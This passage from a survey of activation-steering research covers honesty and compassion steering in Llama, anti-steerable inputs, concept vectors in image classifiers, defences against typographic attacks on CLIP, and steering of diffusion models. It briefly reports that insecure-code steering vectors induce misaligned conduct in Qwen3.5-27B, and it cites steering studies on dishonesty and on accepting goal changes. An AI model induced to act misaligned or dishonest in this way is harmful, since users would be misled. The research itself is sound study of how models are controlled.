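Mirror projection did the least damage, but it also restored less honesty. It recovered 38 of the 69 points lost to the hostile prompt, while fixed addition recovered 51. Some of the difference in damage is to be expected, because weaker steering does less damage with any method. Theory suggests that damage from small edits grows with the square of the effect. If that holds here, reducing the effect of fixed addition from 51 points to 38 would cut its loss from 13 points to about 7, but mirror projection lost only 3. This calculation is rough, because the theory concerns prediction error and not exam scores, but it suggests that leaving some tokens unsteered also reduces damage. On MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, the two methods were almost level, with 77% for fixed addition and 76% for mirror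 projection, up from 54% without steering.

Target projection's poor exam result shows how much these methods depend on where the boundary lies. In Llama, ordinary exam text falls close to the honesty boundary or on the dishonest side of it. Target projection therefore moved many tokens that needed no correction, and it moved each one all the way to the target. Mirror projection presumably moved these tokens much less because they were close to the boundary.

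At the strength that lowered the exam score by 13 points, fixed addition still scored 89 for coherence, compared with 95 for the unsteered model with an honest prompt, so a reader would have noticed little wrong with the prose. Studies that measure only fluency can therefore miss a large loss of ability.

Fixed addition also made answers more repetitive in longer conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%, while it stayed stable under mirror projection. At strengths of 4 and above, fixed addition also lengthened compassionate answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

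Sprejer and colleagues tested the same 70-billion-parameter model and found a 12-point loss, close to the 13-point loss that Herbster and colleagues found for honesty. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two groups used different kinds of vector and steered different behaviours, but it makes either result less likely to be an artefact of one tool.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

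All these scores are averages over inputs that responded differently. In the Qwen3.5-27B sweep, 63 responses were still coherent at α = 3 and 250 were not, so the strength at which the model breaks down varies between requests. Sprejer and colleagues found that behaviour scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, as if steering either worked completely or did nothing. Some of that clustering must come from differences between the 14 requests.

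The standard way of measuring variation between inputs comes from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). Its method and vocabulary are still in use, but its percentages are now of historical interest because the models tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, are several generations old.

Tan and colleagues used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Nearly every set covers a single behaviour or attitude, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, labelled A and B in random order. They computed a difference of means at the position of the answer token and added it at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question and strength, they recorded the gap that underlies the S-shaped curve, which here is the model's raw score (logit)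 for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its logit for the other answer.

Tan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the seven gaps and called its slope the steerability. In an invented example, an input whose gap rises evenly from −2 to +1 as α goes from −1.5 to 1.5 has a steerability of 1. If the gap instead falls from +1 to −0.5 over the same range, the steerability is −0.5, which makes the input anti-steerable.

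Slopes varied widely within every set of questions, and some were negative. In several sets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Sets where steering worked well on average tended to have a single cluster of slopes, while sets where it worked badly often had two, sometimes with one below zero.

Some of the spread came from the answer tokens. Many sets use "Yes" and "No" as answers, and the model was generally easier to steer when the target answer was "Yes". Whether the target was labelled A or B also mattered, but the direction of the effect varied. The model was easier to steer with B as the target on questions about accepting changes to its goals, and with A as the target on questions about its awareness of being a language model.

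Tan and colleagues found that the slope of the line changes. This differs from the familiar bias in which a model is more likely to choose one letter. A bias toward A raises the gap by the same amount at every strength, so it moves the line up without changing its slope.

Such a bias can create anti-steerable inputs. Suppose that each unit of α adds 0.5 to the gap in favour of the behaviour and 1 in favour of the word "Yes". Inputs whose target answer is "Yes" then have a slope of 1.5, and inputs whose target is "No" have a slope of −0.5. If there are equal numbers of each, the average slope is 0.5, so the vector seems to work even though it moves half of the inputs the wrong way.

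Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and the "Yes" and "No" answers when they built their vectors, which should have cancelled any bias toward a particular letter or answer. It isn't clear why the bias remained. It also accounts for only part of the variation, most of which is still unexplained in many datasets.

### A property of the dataset or of the model?

Tan and colleagues ranked the sets of questions by steerability in each of the two models, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.769 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). Because the models differ in size, architecture and training data, this agreement suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviours and the questions used to test them than on the particular model.

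The correlation fell to 0.586 when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Squaring the two correlations gives 0.59 and 0.34, so even with the higher one, the models do not share about 40% of the variation in rank. Two models are a small sample, and both answered in the same multiple-choice format. If that format makes some sets look easier to steer than others, it would affect both models and raise the correlation.

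Changing the prompts also tested whether a vector works outside the setting it came from. Across sets, steerability under the original prompts and under the new ones correlated at 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, though the relation was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). Even a weak relation is a problem, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

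*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) also supports the dataset explanation. The researchers built seven vectors for each of 36 datasets of the same kind, varying whether the training prompts included instructions, worked examples and an answer already filled in. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Yet the seven vectors for a given behaviour performed about equally well, so the wording of the training prompts doesn't explain why some behaviours are easier to steer than others.

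All seven kinds of vector had a positive effect on average, but each had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Overall, about a third of inputs were anti-steerable in this way, ranging from 3% in the most reliable set to 50% in the least reliable. These figures come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Tan and colleagues had also used.

### Two warning signs in the training data

Braun and colleagues then found two measures of the training activations that help predict which behaviours will be unreliable to steer.

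One is how closely the training differences agree. Each training question gives a difference between the activation with the target answer and the activation with the other answer, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Agreement is measured as the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two questions give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) give the same steering vector, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it, so the vector does not closely resemble the change that either question produces.

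The other measure is how well the vector separates positive from negative activations. Braun and colleagues project every training activation onto the line through the two averages and compute the discriminability index:

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations of the positive and negative activations along the line. If the averages lie at +1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a cut halfway between the averages would misclassify about 2% of activations. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and the same cut would misclassify about 31%. Many activations from questions with the "wrong" answer would already lie on the "right" side, so moving along the line can't mean the same thing for every input.

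Sets with high agreement also tended to have high separation, and sets that scored high on these measures had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the most steerable sets, the positive and negative activations formed two tight, separate groups, while in the least steerable sets they overlapped heavily. Experimenters can compute both measures from the training data alone, before any steering, and the definitions aren't limited to text.

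*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a follow-up master's thesis on the same model and the same 36 sets, examines more fully what low separation might mean. Two groups of activations can overlap along the line between their averages and still separate cleanly along another line, so a low d′ may mean either that the model has no single direction for the behaviour or that the difference of means has missed it. Braun therefore also measures separation along the directions found by two standard classifiers, which take into account the shape of the groups as well as their averages. Braun concludes that a straight line is often too simple an approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. The evidence is correlational, and a more direct test would alter the agreement or the separation for one behaviour and check whether its reliability changes.

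Bas and Novak's findings can be compatible with these results, even though they found no clear link between separation and steering success. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between the two was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. But they measured separation as the distance between the averages of the positive and negative examples, without dividing it by the spread. In the invented example above, that distance is 2 in both cases, although d′ is 4 in one and 1 in the other. They also measured success as the trait score itself rather than the change from the unsteered model, so a trait that Llama shows anyway would count as a steering success. A large distance between the averages doesn't predict reliable steering, but a distance that is large relative to the spread may.

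### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The results of Herbster and colleagues also fit the idea that separation matters, in a much larger model and with free text instead of multiple choice. In Llama-3.3-70B, compassionate and dismissive activations were further apart, relative to their spread, than honest and dishonest ones, and steering worked better for compassion. Fixed addition recovered 53 of the 56 points lost to the hostile prompt, compared with 51 of 69 for honesty.

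The results for compassion were also more consistent, with a margin of error of 0.7 points compared with 2.9 for honesty. The honesty test had almost three times as many scenarios, so its individual scores must have varied much more. Two behaviours are too few to establish a correlation, and neither margin measures how many inputs were steered in the wrong direction. The estimate that a third of inputs are anti-steerable is therefore still based on Llama 2 and shouldn't be applied to current models without a new count.

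Newer evidence also suggests that some behaviours have no single direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in two small models that one direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, but five directions together couldn't reliably control refusals in general contexts.

### Judges, layers and answer formats

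Most of the evidence on free text depends on AI judges. Bas and Novak warn that theirs may give higher scores to a caricature than to a subtle, realistic performance, which would inflate the peak of the curve. A coherence score of 49 out of 100 from one judge also cannot be compared with 2.24 out of 5 from another.

Herbster and colleagues did the most to check their judge. They used a separate program that compares the meaning of sentences to measure how similar steered answers were to those of an honest, unsteered model. Similarity peaked at around layers 23 to 26, and the judge's honesty scores were best at layer 26. This supports the judge's ranking of layers, though not the exact size of the effect.

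Tan et al. and Braun et al. read the logits instead of using judges, so they measure only a single token. A vector may make the model choose A over B but have little influence on a paragraph of advice, or it may change the tone of a paragraph without affecting that choice.

Whether steering seems to work can depend on which layers are steered. With the insecure-code vectors at α = 3, steering layers 22 to 25 of Qwen3.5-27B produced the unwanted conduct in 34% of responses, while steering only layers 24 and 25 produced it in 0.3%. (The main results of *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* give 23% for what appears to be the same four-layer setting, so the exact figures are unstable too.) Herbster and colleagues found that the best layer was about a third of the way through Llama-3.3-70B but halfway through Qwen3.6-27B. Bas and Novak used one layer for all 50 behaviours, and Tan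 and colleagues used one per model, so a behaviour that looks unsteerable in either study may be steerable at another layer.

Token positions matter about as much. With the same vector, layer and strength, honesty reached 75 when Herbster and colleagues applied fixed addition to both the prompt and the response, but only 38 when they applied it to the response alone. They chose the best of many layers and strengths using the same test scenarios whose scores they report, which will inflate those scores somewhat. Their MASK results are less likely to be inflated this way, because they reused settings they had already fixed.

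None of these studies measured single inputs over a wide range of strengths. Bas and Novak went up to α = 20 but averaged over questions, while Tan and colleagues looked at single questions but stopped at 1.5. It is therefore unknown whether stronger steering would move anti-steerable inputs in the intended direction. The inverted U also may not describe any individual input. If some inputs peaked at α = 2 and others at α = 8, the average curve would have one broad peak, possibly at a strength that suits neither group.

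## Image classifiers and image encoders: which directions change the answer

An image classifier is simpler to test than a chatbot because it gives one answer per picture, with no prose to become incoherent and no need for an AI judge. Researchers looked for concept directions in classifiers well before steering became common in language models. Their best-known tool is the concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018. It measures how a classifier responds to a tiny step along a direction, whereas steering takes a large step.

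### Tiny steps

To build a CAV for "striped", one collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, records the activations of both at one layer, and trains a linear probe to tell them apart. The CAV, v, is the probe's list of weights. The next step is to calculate, for each picture x, how quickly the score of a class k changes as the activation moves along v:

S(x) = ∇h_k(a) · v

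Here a is the activation that picture x produces at the chosen layer, and h_k is the rest of the network, which turns a into a score for class k. The gradient ∇h_k lists how much that score changes for a small change in each number in a. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the tiger score on 90 of 100 tiger photos, the TCAV score is 0.9.

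In steering terms, S(x) is the slope of the response curve at α = 0. It can't show where the curve levels off or whether it later turns down. The TCAV score also doesn't reflect the size of each slope, so a score of 0.9 is possible whether stripes matter a great deal or hardly at all.

CAVs have other problems that would carry over to steering. The most serious is entanglement, where a vector named after one concept also encodes a related one. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) showed this with synthetic images of coloured, patterned shapes. In one version of the data, all the red shapes were triangles. A network trained on it had a high TCAV score for "red" on the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, only stripes and triangles scored highly.

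A small step along the "red" vector raises the network's score for "striped triangles", but it is unclear whether the network normally uses redness to recognise them. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. That accuracy shows that the network didn't need redness, but it could still have counted red as weak extra evidence without making a mistake, because every red shape was a triangle. The vector for red also tended to point away from those for blue and green, since a shape has only one colour.

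CAVs for the same concept can also give different results in different layers. In a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, results from a late layer suggested that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while results from earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. Nicolson and colleagues prove that adding a vector v in one layer can match adding a fixed vector in a later layer only if the layers in between are linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly each time v is added. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition.

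Some of the jump at the late layer may come from how the TCAV score is calculated. If the class score is a linear function of a layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the TCAV score has to be 0 or 1. Scores could therefore become more extreme near the output even if the concept's role stays the same.

A CAV also depends on where the concept appears in the example pictures. When the pictures all had stripes on the left, the CAV represented "stripes on the left". For a class that depended on striped triangles on the left, this vector scored highly, while the vector for stripes on the right was often no better than chance.

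Whether a vector represents a concept can depend on the choice of comparison pictures. In a test on skin lesions, probes for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random comparison pictures, which is close to guessing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison pictures were lesions that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

### Which features can override CLIP's answer

For large steps, the most systematic evidence comes from the experiments in which Joseph and colleagues clamped CLIP's SAE features one at a time. They summarise a feature's effect on the 5,000-word vocabulary as its steerability:

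S_f = average over pictures of Σ_w (P̃(w) − P(w))²

P(w) and P̃(w) are the probabilities of word w before and after clamping. If clamping splits all the probability equally among n words that started near zero, those words contribute n × (1/n)² = 1/n to the score. A feature that promotes a single word therefore scores about 1, and one that spreads its effect over ten words scores about 0.1. Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1.

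In the last of the encoder's twelve layers, 12,000 of the 49,152 features were tested at a strength of 150. Of those tested, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of these moved practically all the probability to one concept, such as "dragon". An "apache" feature scored about as high as a "tree" feature, but its effect was spread over helicopter-related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

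Most of the remaining features had little effect or spread probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a feature may not affect CLIP's output, it may work only in combination with others, or the vocabulary may lack the right word. The last explanation fits one feature that promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" together, with no single word dominating.

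They chose 150 because larger values had no further effect. The theory for language models predicts a similar plateau, where the output depends on the vector and no longer on the prompt. If that happens here, the "dragon" feature at full strength produces "dragon" for any picture, and steerability at the plateau is a poor guide to how a moderate change would affect a particular picture.

Squaring the changes also hides their direction. A feature that moved half the pictures to "dragon" and the other half to "teapot" would score as high as one that moved them all to "dragon".

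SAE features reached many more concepts than single neurons did. At the last layer, a sample of a quarter of the features (roughly 12,300) reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons (192) reached about 50. But there are 64 times as many features as neurons, and the features reached only one word for every 22 sampled, compared with one for every four neurons. The SAE's advantage here seems to come from having more directions, and a fairer test would compare it with 12,300 random directions.

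A CLIP patch has 3 to 14 times as many active features as a GPT-2 token, which could explain why changing one feature often does so little in CLIP. The gap is widest near the centre of the picture, and it depends partly on how researchers train their SAEs. At one point in CLIP's first layer, making the penalty on active features ten times weaker raised their number from 57 to 598. The GPT-2 SAEs came from a separate project, so some of the gap may come from training choices rather than a difference between pictures and text.

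### Removing a distraction

Steering can also remove something that misleads the model. Joseph and colleagues tried this on two standard tests. In CelebA, the model labels celebrity faces as male or female, and hair colour can mislead it. In Waterbirds, it labels birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the background can mislead it. The team found the SAE features that were more active on pictures with a misleading detail, such as blond hair, and clamped them to zero.

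The usual measure is accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and distraction on which the model is least accurate. Joseph and colleagues selected features using two rules. The strict rule required the best overall and worst-group accuracy on separate validation images, while the relaxed rule allowed accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to 4%.

| Test and rule | Worst group, before → after | All pictures, before → after |
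|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8% → 81.1% | 92.8% → 93.6% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% → 86.7% | 92.8% → 94.7% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% → 24.6% | 68.8% → 69.0% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% → 36.6% | 68.8% → 70.1% |

Overall accuracy didn't fall in any of these cases, and clamping random features to zero changed almost nothing. But the gains under the strict rule are small. CelebA's worst-group scores move in steps of 1/180, which suggests that the group has 180 pictures and that six more were classified correctly. The table shows the best of many combinations of layer and SAE. On Waterbirds under the strict rule, most combinations had no effect, and two made the worst group slightly worse.

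The best layer varied with the distraction. Under the strict rule, it was layer 7 or 8 for hair and layer 2 for backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse property such as a background is easiest to isolate in early layers, before it mixes with other features.

Writing in a picture can also mislead CLIP, because it learned from captioned pictures and recognises words that appear in them. It may classify a dog with "tiger" written across it as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues set 495 features associated with writing to zero in the last layer. Accuracy on three sets of such pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. The best earlier defence, a specially trained addition to the text prompt, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three sets.

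Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, worked on the same problem by editing only part of the network. They treat an image encoder as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to a later component. A circuit is a small set of edges enough to reproduce a behaviour, in this case reading the misleading word. To find the circuit, they replaced the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from the same picture without the word, and discarded the edges where this made little difference.

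For each component in the circuit, and for each patch, they then computed a difference of means, v, between pictures with and without the word, after scaling the activations to length one. The steering edit is

h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h·v) / ‖v‖²

At α = 1, this projects the direction out wherever c is positive and does nothing elsewhere. Mirror projection in language models also changes only the positions that need correction.

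The table gives averages over 13 misleading words, at the strength that cut the attack's success by 90%. An attack succeeds if the model's top answer is the written word.

| Placement of the writing | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy on pictures with writing | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 39.1% → 2.8% |
| Many small words | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 39.4% → 1.6% |
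| Words along the border | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 39.5% → 3.1% |

Normal accuracy fell by about one point for the first two placements and about seven for writing along the border. The drop also depended on the word, and with border writing it was about 2 points for "orange" and about 11 for "mask".

As a control, Żukowska and colleagues applied the same edit to random edges. This reduced accuracy about as much as editing the circuit did, but it reduced the attack's success much less. When they steered only edges outside the circuit, strong edits up to the middle layers made the attack more successful than it was without steering.

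Random edges did better in a second test, which involved matching pictures to captions, some altered to include words for weapons. Steering a circuit for "rifle" lowered the rate of wrong matches to the altered captions from 11.7% to 4.9%, but steering random edges lowered it to 8.8%, so about 40% of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

These small losses don't show that image encoders tolerate steering better than language models, because the edits were of different kinds. The image edits remove a distraction, so the amount of it in the activation limits how large they can be. No such limit applies to the language edits, which add a behaviour and lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's exam accuracy by 12 or 13 points. A fair comparison would need the same kind of edit in both.

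### Strengthening what is already there

Visual Sparse Steering, the method in *Beyond Interpretability*, computes a separate steering vector for each image. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) identifies the features active in CLIP's CLS token for that image. The method multiplies these feature values by γ, decodes both the original and amplified values, and uses the difference as the steering vector. It then adds this vector, scaled by λ, to the CLS activation and rescales the result to the activation's original length.

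Before that last step, the whole procedure amounts to

h′ = h + α(h − b) + αe, where α = λ(γ − 1)

Here b is approximately the average activation over the SAE's training pictures, and e is the SAE's error in rebuilding h. The edit therefore pushes each picture's activation away from the average and exaggerates what makes the picture distinctive. With the best settings on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, α is 1.05, so the distance from the average roughly doubles. If the SAE rebuilt activations perfectly, the method would need only the average activation, not the SAE.

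Steering with an SAE trained on unlabelled pictures from the same dataset raised accuracy on all nine datasets tested. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 61.1% to 64.5% in one version of CLIP and from 64.0% to 68.1% in another. The gain on CUB-200, which has 200 bird species, was only about one percentage point.

Steering did harm when the SAE reconstructed activations poorly, because α multiplies the reconstruction error along with the useful part. The table compares SAEs trained separately on each dataset with one SAE trained on three datasets together (CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet).

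| Dataset | No steering | Own SAE | Shared SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 27.7% | 18.6% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 54.8% | 45.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

A high reconstruction error gives some warning that steering will lower accuracy. Dividing the squared error by the squared distance between the activation and the average gives 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the average. The shared SAE scored about 0.21 on CIFAR-100 but 1.93 on the birds, even though its training pictures included birds. Steering only the pictures with a low error restored accuracy on Aircraft and SUN to the unsteered level but gave up nearly all the possible gain. On EuroSAT, even the strictest cutoff steered 54% of the pictures and left accuracy 1.2 points below the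 unsteered model.

Steering more layers at once also reduced accuracy. In the version of CLIP that scored 64.0% on CIFAR-100 without steering, steering the last layer gave 68.1%, the last two 65.7% and the last three 59.4%. As steering strength increased, accuracy rose to a peak and then declined, similar to the pattern in language models, but it stayed above the unsteered model's accuracy at every strength tested.

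The average gain on CIFAR-100 also hides large differences between classes. Accuracy rose from 55% to 80% on tractors, which CLIP often mistakes for lawn mowers, and from 53% to 74% on men, whom it often mistakes for boys. Accuracy on some other classes fell by smaller amounts.

A further experiment tested whether the SAE was needed. For each picture, the researchers retrieved 50 similar ones, split them into two groups by CLIP's own predictions, and steered towards the most common prediction. On CIFAR-100, a plain difference of means between the groups reached 77.2% and the SAE version 77.1%. On the birds, the plain version fell to 47.9%, below the unsteered model, while the SAE version reached 52.8%. The better steering method depends on the task, as it does in language models.

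### Does the effect on captions grow linearly?

In a vision-language model, steering the image encoder changes what the model writes. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP model whose output already consists of sparse features, so it needs no separate SAE. They widened the output to 55,296 numbers and set negative values to zero. Fewer than 1% of the numbers were active for a typical input. The model reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP trained the same way.

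They connected this encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and asked it to name the main subject in each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they set the features most associated with the true label to zero and raised those most associated with a randomly chosen label to a fixed strength. A sentence-comparison model then measured how similar the answer was to each label.

Qin and colleagues report that the answer's movement away from the true label "scales linearly" with both the steering strength and the number of features changed. They give no measure of fit and no range of strengths over which the relation holds, so their report is weak evidence that the response is linear. A nonsensical answer is also further from the true label, so this measure can keep rising after the model has broken down.

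Movement towards the new label is a better test of steering, and Qin and colleagues do not describe it as linear. It increased at first, but corrupted output limited it. They detected corruption by looking for abnormally long answers, and at high strengths it rose sharply with the number of features changed. They recommend a strength of 2.0 and changing only one or two features. The useful range therefore ends where the output breaks down, as it does in language models steered directly.

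### CLIP is not an ordinary classifier

All the large-step results above come from CLIP or closely related models. Whether a direction changes CLIP's answer depends on the image encoder, the text encoder and the list of words, whereas an ordinary classifier learns its output weights directly from labelled pictures. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits in one ordinary classifier, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and fewer than 10% of its edges were enough for near-perfect accuracy on a class. However, they steered only CLIP, and Nicolson and colleagues, who studied ordinary classifiers, used tiny steps.

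Self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, would be another useful comparison. They don't output class labels, so an experimenter would have to train a classifier on top of the encoder and steer the encoder's activations.

None of the CLIP studies counts anti-steerable pictures the way Tan and colleagues counted anti-steerable text inputs. The TCAV score comes closest. If stripes ought to make "tiger" more likely, one minus the score is the share of tiger photos on which a small step towards stripes has the wrong effect. But the score doesn't measure the effect of larger steps, and entanglement can make it high for an irrelevant concept.

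Accuracy before and after steering gives only the net change, so it can't replace such a count. Żukowska and colleagues' defence against large words lowered normal accuracy from 57.0% to 55.8%. It might have turned right answers wrong on 1.2% of the pictures and left the rest alone, or turned them wrong on 6.2% and corrected another 5%.

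## Image generators: smooth edits, jumps and curved paths

An image classifier runs once per picture, so a steering vector acts on each picture once, but a diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step. Early steps determine the layout, and later ones add texture. If an experimenter adds a vector at every step, each later step starts from a picture the vector has already changed.

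The number of steered steps is therefore part of the steering strength. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) steered an unconditional model (one trained without labels or captions) towards each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos. The model took 100 steps to make a picture, and a separate classifier checked whether the picture showed the intended class. They kept the direction fixed and varied which steps they steered.

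| Steered steps | Pictures showing the intended class |
|---|---|
| First 50 | 24.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 20 | 60.8% |
| Last 30 | 75.6% |
| Last 50 | 90.2% |
| All 100 | 94.3% |

The same α can therefore have very different effects in a four-step model and a 50-step model. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) trained their edits on a 40-step process and used them in a 1,000-step one, so they made each edit 25 times smaller to keep the total edit the same.

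An edit's effects can also cancel out within a step. The network estimates the noise in the current picture, and the sampler uses that estimate to produce the next picture. A common sampler combines an estimate of the finished picture with some noise to put back, and it computes both from the network's noise estimate. Shifting the noise estimate moves the two in opposite directions, and Kwon and colleagues proved that the changes nearly cancel. They therefore let their edit affect only the estimate of the finished picture. Wang and colleagues let theirs affect both and still steered well, but they used very strong edits. On CIFAR-10, each edit vector was as long as the activation itself, and they then doubled its effect on the estimate of the finished picture.

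### The early case for straight lines

Kwon and colleagues studied U-Nets, which shrink a picture to a small grid and then expand it again. They edited the bottleneck, where the grid is smallest. Each model made one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches. They reported that a bottleneck edit has the same effect on different pictures, and that this effect grows and shrinks with the edit's strength. They also reported that edits can be combined, stay roughly the same across the steps of generating a picture, and don't reduce its quality.

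To test whether an edit worked on other pictures, they optimised one to make a single face smile, then added it to other faces. Those faces smiled too, whereas an edit to the noise estimate distorted them. To test scaling, they multiplied a smile edit by a range of positive and negative numbers. The smile grew and faded gradually, even at negative strengths that training had not covered.

Readers have to judge both results from example pictures. The scaling test also used a small network to compute a new edit for each picture and step, rather than one fixed direction. So the test suggests that each face has a fairly straight path towards a smile, but not that all faces share the same path.

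A follow-up, *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), came closer to testing a shared direction. The researchers averaged an edit over 20 random samples, then over the steps as well. Both averages had almost the same effect on real photos of faces as the original edit, though the researchers showed only two examples.

Kwon and colleagues asked 80 people to compare the quality of their edits with that of a fine-tuned model's edits. On familiar face attributes, people preferred the quality of the steered pictures 98% of the time. Steering therefore did less damage than one rival method, but this comparison doesn't measure how much damage it did.

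Later studies found that the bottleneck isn't always a good place to steer. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reached 97.9% accuracy by steering a block just before the bottleneck, but only 47.4% at the bottleneck. In that model the bottleneck is only a 4 × 4 grid, and "skip connections" carry unedited information around it. They did steer at the bottleneck for faces, where it was an 8 × 8 grid, and 96% of the pictures had the requested gender and age. The early results may therefore be partly due to larger pictures.

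### Does one direction work at every noise level?

Reusing a vector at every denoising step assumes that the concept's direction stays the same throughout. *SCALEX* (2025) describes raw bottleneck activations as noisy and highly dependent on the step, but notes that trained directions can stay consistent.

Wang and colleagues tested this by adding different amounts of noise to labelled photos and comparing the activation directions at each noise level. Directions at low noise were similar to those at intermediate noise but not at high noise. At high noise, linear probes could hardly separate the classes, so there was little signal for learning a direction from the labelled photos. This fits the poor result from steering only the first 50 steps.

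They also give a simple model of why the direction drifts. Suppose the activations of two classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. The best direction for separating them then has components proportional to

aᵢ / (νᵢ + σ²)

Here aᵢ is the difference between the class averages along component i, νᵢ is the natural variance along it, and σ is the noise level. If the variance is the same along every component, the direction is the same at every noise level. In a made-up example with two components, both differences are 1 and the variances are 0.1 and 1. The direction turns by 21° as σ rises from 0.2 to 1, and by 37° as it rises from 0.2 to 10. A vector learned at low noise should therefore work at nearby noise levels and gradually lose accuracy further away.

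SAE features also carry over between steps. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on what four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps, add to the picture during one-step generation. Without retraining, the SAEs reconstructed activations well in four-step generation and throughout 20 steps of the original SDXL. Switching features on also changed the pictures those models made.

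Surkov and colleagues found that after the first few steps, mostly the same features were active from one step to the next. They compared only neighbouring steps, so the active features could still change slowly over many steps. But in *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) also took vectors from one step of SDXL Turbo and used them successfully at every step of SDXL. SDXL Turbo was made from SDXL, so vectors may transfer between them more easily than between unrelated models.

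SAE features also steered somewhat more precisely than plain activation vectors. Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, such as a pig and a bunny, and moved features from one into the other. For eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features came closer to the requested result than plain steering that changed the picture by the same overall amount. Plain steering was highly effective, and the SAE results approached those of plain steering as the researchers moved more features.

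### Where a straight line misses the middle

The evidence so far mostly concerns whether an attribute appears and whether it looks stronger as steering strength increases. Butt and colleagues tested whether steering passes through the right intermediate states. They used FLUX.1, a text-to-image model built from transformer blocks instead of a U-Net. They chose ten concepts that come in degrees and wrote five ordered levels for each. Hair, for example, went from straight through slightly wavy, wavy and curly to coily. They generated all five levels from the same starting noise and prompt template, changing only the words for the level. This showed what the model itself produces for each intermediate level.

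They then recorded what block 18 adds to each image patch and drew a line from the average for the first level to the average for the last. For each middle level, they measured how much of its displacement from the first level was at right angles to this line. Their measure, ρ, is 0 for a level on the line and 1 for a displacement entirely at right angles. ρ was above 0.4 for every middle level and usually above 0.7.

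Butt and colleagues take a ρ of 0.7 to mean that at most 30% of the displacement lies along the line. That is correct if ρ compares squared lengths. If it compares plain lengths, the figure is 71%, by Pythagoras's theorem. A level can also lie off the line even if the concept isn't curved, because the words "wavy" and "curly" may each add something to the activation that is unrelated to the amount of curl.

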